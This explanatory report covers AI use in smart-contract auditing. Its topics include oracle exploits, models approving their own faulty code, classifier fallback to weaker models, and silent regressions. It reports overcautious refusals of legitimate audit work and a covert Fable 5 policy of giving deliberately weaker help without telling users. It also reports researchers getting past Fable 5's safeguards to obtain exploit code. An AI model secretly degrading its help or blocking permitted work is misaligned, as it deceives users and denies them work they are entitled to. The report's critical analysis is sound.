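| 27 August 2026 | An attacker drove up the price of a thinly traded token, MAMO, and borrowed against it | Almost $9 million taken |

The November failure should have prompted Moonwell to check for implausible prices. The oracle priced one wrsETH at about 1.65 million ETH, or $5.8 billion. An attacker exploited the error within 30 seconds, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction* (2025), so even the four-minute response in February would have been too slow. A contract that rejected extreme price changes could have prevented both losses. Testing before launch would have helped only in February, because in November the feed failed after launch.

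Such a limit might not have stopped the October attack. Anthias Labs' *Moonwell Oracle Exploit Timeline* (2025) explains that the attacker borrowed undervalued tokens worth 85–88% of the collateral at Moonwell's prices, then sold them for more on an exchange. Ignoring fees, borrowing at 88% was profitable if the market price was more than about 1.14 times the oracle's price (1 / 0.88). A limit strict enough to catch a 14% error would also reject many correct prices during a crash.

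In the August attack, the attacker actually raised MAMO's market price, so the attack did not require an oracle error. Harrison reports that the attacker spent $7 million on MAMO, lost an estimated $3.8 million reselling it, and still made a profit of roughly $5 million. A lower cap on borrowing against thinly traded tokens would have made the attack unprofitable.

None of the accounts of the other three failures mentions AI-written code. Moonwell had pricing problems before Claude worked on pull request 578, and they continued after the AI-assisted error became public.

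### Models that approved their own mistakes

In *Articulate but Wrong*, Purnachandra Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026) tested whether a model can recognise errors in code it has written. They asked 11 models to translate 60 short programs from Python 2 to Python 3, a newer version of the programming language. Each model translated every program with three different prompts, for a total of 1,980 translations.

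Twenty of the programs contained code that would still run in Python 3 but could give different results. In Python 2, for example, 5/2 is 2, because dividing whole numbers drops the remainder. In Python 3 it is 2.5, so a translator has to use a different operator to preserve the program's behaviour. The researchers ran every translation and compared its results with the original's. The models changed the behaviour in 262 of the 660 translations of these programs (39.7%), compared with 7% for programs that needed no changes.

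The researchers then showed each model the original program and the model's own translation, without revealing who had written the translation, and asked whether the two behaved the same way. The models approved 83 of the 262 faulty translations, or 31.7%. In one case, the model correctly explained that the division operator works differently in the two versions of Python, then concluded that the behaviour was unchanged because both programs used the same operator.

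The average was about one in three, but the rate varied widely between models. Three models made 70 of the 83 wrong approvals, while six approved none of their own errors. The worst approved all 25 of its faulty translations. It appears to be Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, because the researchers labelled the models in order of their identifiers. The six that approved none of their errors may have been good reviewers or just very strict ones, since a model that rejected everything would get the same result. The paper doesn't give the share of correct translations that each model rejected.

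The results also depend on a strict definition of changed behaviour. The researchers counted a translation as faulty if it returned 2.0 instead of 2, which can break a program that needs a whole number but often makes no difference. When they treated the two as equal, the share of faulty translations fell from 39.7% to about 26.7%.

The Moonwell error was similar in that the code ran normally and produced a valid number with the wrong meaning. But the study used programs of at most ten lines and tested mostly older models, none of them a version of Claude Opus. Its reviewers could also compare the translation with the original program, while Moonwell's had to work out what the price should have been.

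It is also unclear whether any model at Moonwell reviewed its own work. Claude may not have written the faulty setting, and Copilot can run on models from several companies. Purnachandra Reddy and colleagues did not have the models review each other's translations, so their results can't show whether a different model would have done better. Still, the study gives developers a reason not to rely on a model's approval of its own code unless they've measured how often that model catches its own errors.

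### When several checks miss the same error

Reviewers who share a blind spot can all miss a real error, just as a shared misconception led Cecuro's five agents to agree on a false finding. If four reviewers each catch 60% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, all four would miss 0.4⁴ = 2.6% of errors. But if none of them looks for a kind of error that makes up a fifth of the total, they would all miss at least 20%, and adding similar reviewers would not catch those errors.

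These numbers are invented, but Moonwell's reviewers did share a blind spot. Claude, Copilot and the human reviewer apparently all judged the change by reading the code, and the voters probably relied on the description and the earlier reviews.

The $1.12 price appears only when someone runs the code, and there is no sign that any reviewer, human or AI, looked at the output before launch. Rekt suggests that a person who saw that price might have sensed that something was wrong, while a model would not, but this case doesn't appear to test that difference. Anthias Labs caught the error within minutes because its monitoring systems checked the price the oracle was reporting.

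## Claude Fable 5 and Codex: security requests passed to weaker models

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were passing requests that looked like hacking to less capable models, a practice called fallback. A request to audit a smart contract can easily trigger it, and users could not always tell which model had done their work.

### Why a repair looks like an attack

Both companies screen requests with classifiers, automated systems that check for signs of misuse. A classifier has little information beyond the text of a request. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a developer planning to fix the flaws or from someone planning to exploit them.

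The problem is worse for smart contracts than for most software because the source code of most protocols is public, so a thief can submit someone else's contract and claim to own it. The thief would send the same files and question as an honest developer, and the correct answer would be the same. Both would also write a test attack to confirm the flaw, so a classifier that blocks attack code also blocks an auditor's best check against false alarms.

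Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classes finding vulnerabilities as ambiguous. The company's classifiers for Claude Fable 5 block ambiguous requests as well as clearly harmful ones. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Suppose that one vulnerability request in 1,000 comes from a thief, and that a classifier flags 99% of the thieves' requests and 10% of the honest ones. It would flag about 100 honest requests for every malicious one. A company might still accept that, since a theft does far more harm than an inconvenience, especially if the honest users still get an answer from another model.

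### The release of Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of companies because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. On 9 June, the company released the successor to those partners as Mythos 5, for defensive work, and to the public as Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* announced that Claude Opus 4.8 would answer requests that the classifiers linked to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this fallback happened and said that fewer than 5% of sessions involved one. It argued that the new model could make cyberattacks much easier and cheaper, that strict safeguards allowed an earlier release, and that an answer from Opus was better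 than a refusal.

The 5% figure is an average over all users, and Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* points out that security teams are not typical users. A day after the release, Protos' *Anthropic’s new model refuses to find smart contract vulnerabilities* collected complaints from people who work on cryptocurrency software. Joseph Delong, who runs Colossus Pay, wrote that Fable 5 "outright refuses to do a smart contract audit". Banteg, a developer at the DeFi protocol Yearn, said the safeguards stopped every security-related prompt. Zeng Jiajun, who founded a wallet recovery tool, found the model too sensitive even for developing an Ethereum app.

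Protos described users being redirected to Opus, while Delong described a refusal. Both can happen because Opus has its own safeguards and may block the same request. None of the critics counted how often either happened.

Opus 4.8 was a decent substitute. Hornby had used it to find the Zcash flaw 11 days before Fable 5 came out. An auditor whose requests went to Opus lost the improvement Fable 5 offered but could still do useful work, unless Opus also refused.

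### A covert limit on AI research

Fable 5 also had a hidden restriction, unrelated to security, on cutting-edge AI work such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, its safety documentation, disclosed the policy. Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but it would deliberately give weaker help without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect 0.03% of traffic and said it would avoid helping those most willing to break its terms.

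The reaction was angry. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, said losing access in an underhand way was "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

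On 10 June, a day after the release, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) welcomed this but wanted the company to drop the restriction altogether.

A covert limit of this kind would be particularly harmful in an audit, even though contract auditors were not the target. If a notice appears, the auditor can record that another model did part of the work and have someone recheck that part. Without a notice, the only sign might be a shorter list of findings, which a sound contract would also produce.

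### Nineteen days without the model

On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had relied on export controls. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

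The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the flaws it had been shown were minor and already known. It said that recalling models for such a narrow failure would, if done across the industry, "essentially halt all new model deployments". It supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

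Anthropic later reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. The company had an interest in playing down the incident, but its comparison suggests that blocking Fable 5 would not have stopped an attacker from finding these flaws.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described widespread frustration during the suspension. An auditor who started a two-week review with Fable 5 on 10 June would have had to finish it with another model.

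The restored version used a new Anthropic classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The news digest AInauten reported that the model's score on the coding benchmark Apex Sway had fallen about 10 points since June. That benchmark does not measure contract auditing, and the new classifier may not explain the whole drop. Still, an auditor who ran the same prompt in June and July could have received answers from different models under the same product name.

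### GPT-5.3-Codex and the switch to GPT-5.2

OpenAI had introduced a similar fallback four months earlier. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model the company treated as having high capability in cybersecurity. According to its system card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but could not rule it out. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for users of its coding agent Codex, explained that automated monitors would send high-risk traffic to the older GPT-5.2. The company expected this to affect very little traffic, but warned that the monitors might flag legitimate security work or work unrelated to security.

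OpenAI began passing requests to a fallback model before it notified users of the switch. The first notices appeared only in the latest test version of Codex's command-line program, and OpenAI promised to add them to its other clients within days. Until then, users of those clients could select GPT-5.3-Codex, receive work from GPT-5.2 and find out only by reading the logs of requests to OpenAI's servers, which included the name of the model that had answered.

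In *Ask HN*, a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, a user posted one such log. The user had requested GPT-5.3-Codex on 12 February, but the response named the December 2025 version of GPT-5.2. A participant who had already verified their identity with OpenAI said the problem had come back and the difference in quality was apparent. A bug had reportedly flagged some accounts by mistake before OpenAI fixed it. The log proves that a switch took place, but it can't be used to estimate how common switches were.

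OpenAI initially applied many of its checks to whole accounts and planned to switch to checking individual requests later. A flag could therefore affect the rest of an audit, including harmless steps such as summarising the documentation.

The switch may not have made audits any worse, since GPT-5.3-Codex was not clearly better than GPT-5.2 at finding flaws when Peng and colleagues tested them on EVMbench. But auditors and anyone who publishes a benchmark still need to know which model did the work. If testers in that period did not check their logs, some results credited to GPT-5.3-Codex could have come from GPT-5.2.

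In a July blog post, the developer Vaughan (2026) wrote that Codex was still passing flagged requests to GPT-5.2, even when the user had chosen the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol, and was hiding some responses completely. The post is weak evidence of how the system worked, but if it is right, each new release widened the gap between the model users chose and the one they might get.

### What happens to an audit under way

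According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page that also covers Fable 5.1, the system runs a blocked request again on an Opus model, shows a notice and labels the answer with that model's name. The conversation stays on Opus unless the user switches back. Users can choose to have the conversation pause instead of switching models. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, so an old audit report or an attack test in the repository might trigger a switch.

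A low rate of false flags can therefore affect much of an audit. Suppose an audit takes 100 requests, each with an independent 2% chance of triggering the classifier. The chance of at least one switch is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87%.

Fable would answer an average of 98 if only the flagged requests went to Opus, but it answers only about 42 if the conversation stays on Opus after the first switch.

Companies that build their own audit tools usually connect to the model through Anthropic's API, where fallback is off by default. A blocked request returns a code that normally means success and a separate field that gives the reason the model stopped. A badly written audit tool might check only the code and record the blocked request as a review with no findings.

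| Case | What users could see | What the logs showed | Effect on an audit under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's security fallback | A notice and a label on the answer | Through the API, the reason the model stopped | Opus took over, or the work stopped |
| Fable 5's covert limit | Nothing in the answer | No published evidence of any record | None intended, as it covered only AI research |
| Fable 5's shutdown | A public announcement | Not applicable | The user had to wait or change models |
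| GPT-5.3-Codex's fallback | A notice, in some clients before others | The model that answered | GPT-5.2 took over, sometimes for later requests too |

### Verified access for defenders

Both companies let security professionals apply for fewer restrictions. OpenAI started a pilot with GPT-5.3-Codex in which individuals verified their identity online and companies could request access for a whole team. One customer complained in *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud* about having to provide government ID and a video selfie despite paying $2,400 a year.

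OpenAI's programme now has two parts, Daybreak Blue for defence and Daybreak Red for authorised attacks. Hyrax (2026), a software company, reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber on 10 August only through Daybreak. The model's training covered finding unknown flaws and developing exploits. Individuals in Daybreak Blue need extra account security and a physical security key, and can lose approval if they stop using either, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*.

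Anthropic's programme originally covered only its Opus and Sonnet models, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*. Since 6 October it has also included Mythos, beginning with version 5.1. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers:

- Defense Access covers work such as checking whether reported flaws are real. Individuals can apply, including bug bounty hunters, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
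- Red Team Access covers authorised attacks and exploit development. Only organisations can apply, and decisions are taking longer than the two-week target.
- Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews applications together with the US government.

It isn't obvious which tier a contract auditor needs, because writing a test attack to check a flaw is also exploit development. By default, approval covers only the applicant's own code and independent bug bounty research. To work for clients, an audit firm needs a second approval, which takes about a week. It can get one if its own staff run the model and clients receive only reviewed reports. Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let customers prompt the model themselves. From 15 December, the lowest tier will also require stronger login security and stop accepting long-lived access keys.

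Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes another objection, that the two companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. A large audit firm can handle the paperwork, but a small developer may not know that the programmes exist. The many researchers in this industry who work under pseudonyms would have to identify themselves to Anthropic or OpenAI.

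Whether the restrictions protect contracts overall depends on who has to use the weaker models. If verified auditors can use Mythos and attackers can't, auditors will probably find some flaws first. But attackers can still use older models, which were already finding new flaws in live contracts in 2025. A developer who falls back to Opus 4.8 may have no advantage over an attacker who uses a similar model.

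Anthropic has tried to extend the benefits of Claude Mythos 5 to more people without giving them direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that the risk is much lower if users receive only a specific output, such as a repair or an alert. That would suit a developer who wants a list of repairs but would be less useful to an auditor who needs to question the model about a doubtful finding.

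### The rules in December 2026

On 9 November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which again share the same underlying model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that Fable keeps strong cybersecurity safeguards and that organisations can apply for Mythos. The announcement doesn't make clear which model answers when Fable 5.2 falls back. Fable 5 and 5.1 still fall back to Opus 4.8, and their help page tells users to expect high fallback rates even for routine security tasks.

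Opus 5.5 is less capable than Fable 5.2 and has looser rules. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, anyone may use it to scan source code for vulnerabilities. Requests to write exploits, test systems by attacking them or scan compiled programs may fall back to Opus 4.8. The restriction on compiled programs probably affects audits of contracts with no published source code.

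Choosing the stronger model could therefore produce a weaker audit. If Fable 5.2 follows the same rules as 5.1, an auditor who selects it may have much of the work done by Opus 4.8, while one who selects Opus 5.5 gets that newer model for the same code. Dedaub's autumn results for Fable 5.1 may also include some answers from Opus.

OpenAI's rules for its general models are harder to establish. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, it reviewed code and repaired flaws but refused to write even a demonstration exploit, according to Qiaeru's *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had said that advanced security work would go first to a group of testers and then to members of Daybreak Blue. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers included the US government and that OpenAI declined to name the companies involved.

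OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards might stop legitimate work, including long agent tasks unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that users of ChatGPT or Codex may be asked to review a flagged action, while a task running through the API stops. It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra, the current version, follows exactly the same rules.

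The rules for the specialised models are clearer. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* covers GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, which only approved users can access. If a customer's activity looks suspicious enough, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access, and requests return an error labelled "cyber_policy". If an organisation doesn't identify its individual users to OpenAI, the whole organisation can lose access, so one flagged employee could interrupt every audit at a firm. OpenAI can also block single requests from customers whose data it doesn't retain, sometimes partway through an answer. The document describes no fallback to a weaker model, so an interruption is easy to notice but may leave the work unfinished.

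### The unmeasured effect on recall

No published test appears to measure how fallback changes the share of flaws an audit finds. The closest evidence is on how often fallback happens. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 fell back on about 8% of tasks in a general test by Artificial Analysis, mostly on science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Vals AI published one set of scores that included Opus's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

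The contrast was more extreme in Anthropic's own launch results, where Mythos 5 scored 83.8% on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and Fable 5 scored zero. Anthropic had set Fable to block flagged requests without passing them to Opus, so the zero reflects how thoroughly the classifiers worked and doesn't measure how well a user would do if Opus handled those requests.

The effect on recall depends on how much of the code the weaker model reviews. If the stronger model finds a share *a* of the flaws it looks for, the weaker one finds a share *b*, and the weaker one is responsible for a fraction *f* of the flaws, then

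recall = (1 − f) × a + f × b.

With invented values of 60% for *a*, 45% for *b* and 80% for *f*, recall would be 48%. If the flagged requests received no answer, it would be 12%. Fallback would lower recall by 12 percentage points from *a*, and refusal would lower it by 48, which supports Anthropic's claim that an answer from Opus is better than none.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 differ only in their safeguards, so comparing them would be a fairly clean test of how safeguards affect auditing. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gaps between their benchmark scores to those safeguards. The gap is only 0.7 points on a test of scientific research, but the company gives cybersecurity scores only for Mythos. An audit firm with approval for Mythos could run both models several times on contracts it has already audited, and record which model answered each request.

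## Changes in model performance that users are not told about

When a safeguard passes a request to a weaker model, the logs usually show which model answered. An AI system can also get worse while its name stays the same. A silent capability regression is a fall in what the system can do that its users are not told about and do not readily notice. It can have four causes:

- A company releases a new version that is better on average but worse at some tasks, as may have happened when GPT-5.3-Codex scored below GPT-5.2 at finding flaws.
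- A fault develops in the serving system, the computers and software that run the model.
- The company changes a default setting, such as how long the model reasons, or the standing instructions that accompany every request.
- A reseller supplies a different model from the one it advertises.

A model could also underperform deliberately, but none of the cases below involves that.

### Why an audit hides the change

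Someone who uses a model to write software often finds out about its mistakes when the program fails. An auditor who uses a model to find flaws can't tell from its list whether it missed any. An empty list can mean that the code is sound or that the model failed to find its flaws.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) formally defines this problem as a system failing while every measurement in use looks the way it would if the system were working. Bajaj separates failures that no available measurement could reveal from those that a missing check would reveal. A decline in an auditor's performance is normally of the second kind, because users could detect it by testing the auditor on code with known flaws. Bajaj also classed 53% of 36 public AI incidents as silent, but this is partly because the definitions make some types of failure silent automatically. The sample also can't include failures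 that nobody has discovered.

Suppose that 30% of contracts have one serious flaw each, and that a reviewer finds 60% of such flaws and raises no false alarms. The share of reports with no findings is

0.70 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 82%.

If the reviewer's recall falls to 50%, the share of reports that list no flaws rises only to 85%. The chance that a contract with such a report has a flaw rises from about 15% to 18%. A client with only one report can't detect either change.

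### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart. They gave each version 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and asked it to reason step by step about whether each number was prime. Accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. The June version had stopped writing out its reasoning, so its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4, and it labeled almost every number as not prime. The older GPT-3.5 improved over the same period, from 50% to 76%.

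The researchers also tested GPT-4 on 50 easy programming problems. The share of its answers that ran as submitted and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%. However, the June version had put formatting marks around its code, and once the researchers removed them, its score was 70%. It had become better at programming but worse at following the instruction to return only code. An audit tool that reads a model's output automatically could similarly record no findings when the model has reported several.

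The paper's first version had tested only prime numbers. In a reply titled *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tested 500 composite numbers. They concluded that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so neither could do the task. In their view, the study had measured behaviour (what a model does in response to a particular prompt) rather than capability (what it can do). Companies regularly fine-tune their models. This additional training is cheap and can change behaviour a lot while leaving capability much the same.

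The revised paper answers part of this objection, because a model that always guessed "prime" would have scored 50% on the paper's balanced set, not 84%. The two results may still be compatible. Narayanan and Kapoor left out composite numbers with a factor below 30, while Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew theirs at random from a range where about 95% of composites have such a factor. The March version may have recognised composites with small factors and guessed that every other number was prime.

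The distinction between behaviour and capability matters because a new prompt can restore a lost behaviour but not a lost capability. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that both losses can affect users in much the same way, since prompts that used to work may stop working. An auditor who doesn't know that the model has changed has no reason to look for a new prompt.

### Faults in Anthropic's servers in 2025

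In August 2025, users began complaining that Claude's answers had become worse. In Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September, the company blamed three faults in its serving system:

| Began | Fault | Models affected | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4 | 4 September |
| 25 August | A wrong setting produced stray Thai or Chinese characters and errors in code | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
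| 25 or 26 August | A software error sometimes discarded the most likely next token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 to 12 September |

The routing fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how the servers shared work raised that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one request sent to the wrong servers. On Amazon's cloud service, the fault never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

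These averages understate the effect on the users who were hit hardest, because follow-up requests tended to go to the same server. One auditor could have done most of a review on the wrong servers while a colleague using the same model and prompts noticed nothing.

Anthropic concedes that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so the tests didn't detect the problems users were reporting, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The fault was also too rare at first to change average scores much. If 0.8% of requests had failed completely, a score of 60% would have fallen only to 59.5%. At the 16% peak, it would have fallen to about 50%, but the misrouted requests still received answers, though worse ones, so the actual drop would have been smaller.

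Users learned about the problem slowly. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quoted a notice on 9 September saying that the routing fault had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests since 5 August. According to its incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic announced on 12 September that it had identified the root causes. It published the 16% figure five days later, in its full account. An auditor who delivered a report in mid-August would have waited about a month for a reason to recheck it.

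### Changed defaults and instructions

User complaints don't always lead to a clear cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), published on 31 October, describes how OpenAI's Codex team investigated claims that its coding agent had got worse. The team found no single large fault that explained a steady decline. It blamed a combination of smaller faults and gradual shifts in behaviour, some of them encouraged by new features such as compaction, which condenses the earlier part of a long conversation.

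Anthropic found more definite causes when it investigated new complaints in the spring of 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which it published on 23 April, describes three changes to Claude Code and related products. The changes did not affect companies that used the API.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users had to wait so long that the program seemed frozen. It announced this in a message inside the program, so the change was not strictly silent, but most users kept the new default even after reminders that they could change it. Anthropic restored the old setting on 7 April.

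The second problem was a bug that began on 26 March. Anthropic meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the program deleted it again at every later step. Claude kept working with little record of why it had made its earlier decisions. In an audit, an agent might lose its record of why it had considered a function suspicious. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

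On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail. Weeks of internal tests had shown no harm, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April. An audit's final response may be the list of findings, and 100 words is barely enough to explain one finding. The instruction could therefore have affected audits more than ordinary coding, though no published test measured this.

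The deletion bug had gone unnoticed through several human and automated code reviews, many tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic describes idle sessions as a corner case, but Willison (2026) estimated that he spent more time in sessions he had left and resumed than in new ones. An auditor who works on one protocol for two weeks could easily do the same.

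Anthropic later had two models review the faulty code change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant repositories, and Opus 4.6 did not. The company doesn't report how many times it ran each model or how many false alarms the models raised, so this is only slight evidence that the newer model was a better reviewer.

### Resellers that supply a different model

Some people buy access to language models from unofficial resellers because the official service is too expensive or isn't available in their country. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 of these resellers, which they call shadow APIs, in the code of 187 research papers. They tested eight models at each of three popular resellers. Their main method, fingerprinting, compares a model's answers to chosen questions with those of known models.

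In 11 of the 24 cases (46%), the closest match was not the advertised model. In another three, the advertised model was the closest match but a poor one. When the researchers tried the method on services they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged those running the advertised model 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 tests would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, too few to explain the 11 mismatches.

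It is less certain which models the resellers were really using, because the method can only match them to models on its list. In four of the 11 cases, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the customer had asked for, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, so a mismatch isn't necessarily a downgrade.

A correct fingerprint doesn't guarantee normal performance. All three services appeared to supply the real Gemini 2.5 Flash, but their versions answered about 37% of medical test questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. The three scores were almost identical, so the services may have shared a supplier or a setting, but Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause.

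Some tests may miss a model substitution. One service that offered GPT-4o-mini seemed to supply Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, instead. The two models scored 44.6% and 42.9% on graduate-level science questions, but 14.4% and 3.3% on competition mathematics. In an audit, a substitute model might likewise catch missing permission checks but overlook subtle accounting errors, although the study included no audits.

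The study excluded resellers that disclose where they send requests, such as OpenRouter, so its results don't cast doubt on the EVMbench tests that Peng and colleagues ran through that service.

### What companies disclose

A user who wants to avoid surprises can request a snapshot, a fixed version of a model, instead of an alias, a general name that the company can redirect to newer versions. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined how well nine model companies and seven hosting services document such changes. They define a silent update as an undisclosed change that materially affects a system's behaviour, for better or worse. The change may be to the model itself, to the surrounding system (such as its instructions, safety classifiers or routing), or to only one of the products that use the model.

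They scored the companies on 29 questions, using public documents and ordinary access to the models. The average was 44% of the maximum. OpenAI scored the most points, with 23 out of 37, and Meta the fewest, with 8. The results that matter most to an auditor are these:

| What the company provides | Companies, of 9 |
|---|---|
| Dated or numbered versions | 9 |
| Numerical results of safety tests | 7 |
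| Documentation of how to request a fixed snapshot | 5 |
| A central list of which snapshot each alias refers to | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A way for outsiders to check that the model they receive is the one tested | 0 |

The model behind an alias can change often. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" referred to ten documented releases over 19 months. Requesting a particular snapshot avoids this problem, but it keeps only the model constant. It would not have prevented Anthropic's 2025 faults, which arose in the software that ran the models.

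Better records are possible. The hosting service Replicate labels each version of a model with a hash, a code calculated from its contents, and keeps old versions available. An auditor could put the hash in a report and request the same version a year later, though they would still have to trust that Replicate was running that version.

Independent tests could partly make up for poor disclosure, but Abraham and Bucknall count six companies whose terms restrict such tests. Cohere explicitly bans benchmarking. The other five, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have broader rules against using their models for competing products, which might or might not cover a test by an audit firm. The study measures only disclosure, so it can't show how often companies update models silently or how many of those updates make a model worse. One person did the scoring, and a co-author checked the evidence for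 the scores.

Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger for disclosure. A large change in capability or in what the model refuses to do would require new safety tests. A measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation. Any change to a component, such as the instructions, the routing or the amount of reasoning allowed, would go into a public log within a fixed time. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrations, and they acknowledge that companies might tune their models to the chosen tests.

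The log would probably help auditors most. It would have recorded the lower reasoning effort and the 100-word limit. It could not have described faults that Anthropic didn't yet know about, but an entry for the routing change on 29 August would have given users a date to compare with their complaints.

### Answers that get worse when a model improves

Even an announced update can have effects that nobody mentions. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied negative flips, questions that an old model answers correctly and its successor gets wrong. In all six pairs of open models they compared, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the newer model was more accurate on average, by 4 to 29 percentage points. But on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the newer model in each of the five closely related pairs failed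 10 to 17 problems that its predecessor had solved.

If users could predict the flips, they could send those questions to the old model or to a person. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs, including the new model's confidence and the difference between the probabilities the two versions assign to the same text. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics. Comparing the two versions helped more often on programming, where a model can confidently write code that fails. No sign worked best for every task and pair of models.

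The flips were not simply the hardest questions, either. Sheng and Lu tested whether the old model had been less confident about the answers that later went wrong. On HumanEval, the five pairs of closely related models scored between 0.44 and 0.64 on this test, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. An auditor therefore can't assume that an update will affect only the detection of obscure flaws.

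They also tried sending the 10% of questions that looked riskiest back to the old model. In the best of three highlighted cases, this corrected 29% of the flips but raised overall accuracy by only 1.8 points, because the old model got some of the other questions wrong. The researchers chose the warning sign after seeing the results, so a real user would probably do worse. Most auditors couldn't use the method because it needs internal data that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't expose. It also requires the old model to remain available.

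### Checks before adopting a new version

A simpler precaution is to test each new version before relying on it. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose that users first write down what the model must do, such as produce code that passes certain tests. Users would then group test questions by type of risk and score each group separately, so that a gain in one can't hide a loss in another. If any group's score fell below its threshold, a person would review the new version before anyone used it.

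For a contract auditor, the groups might be access control, accounting, price oracles and signatures. The review works well for an announced release. But if a company updates a model without changing its name, there is no release to hold back, so the auditor would have to repeat the tests regularly and stop using the model if the scores fell.

Chishti and colleagues tried the approach by hand on seven Claude models, with 25 questions and three to five runs of each. Access-control code stayed fairly stable, while tasks that required a strict output format varied more. Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day, but its version the next day failed a test for safe encoding. The researchers suggest that Anthropic had silently changed something, but chance could also explain the difference. If a model writes a function correctly 80% of the time, a pass followed by a failure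 has a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%.

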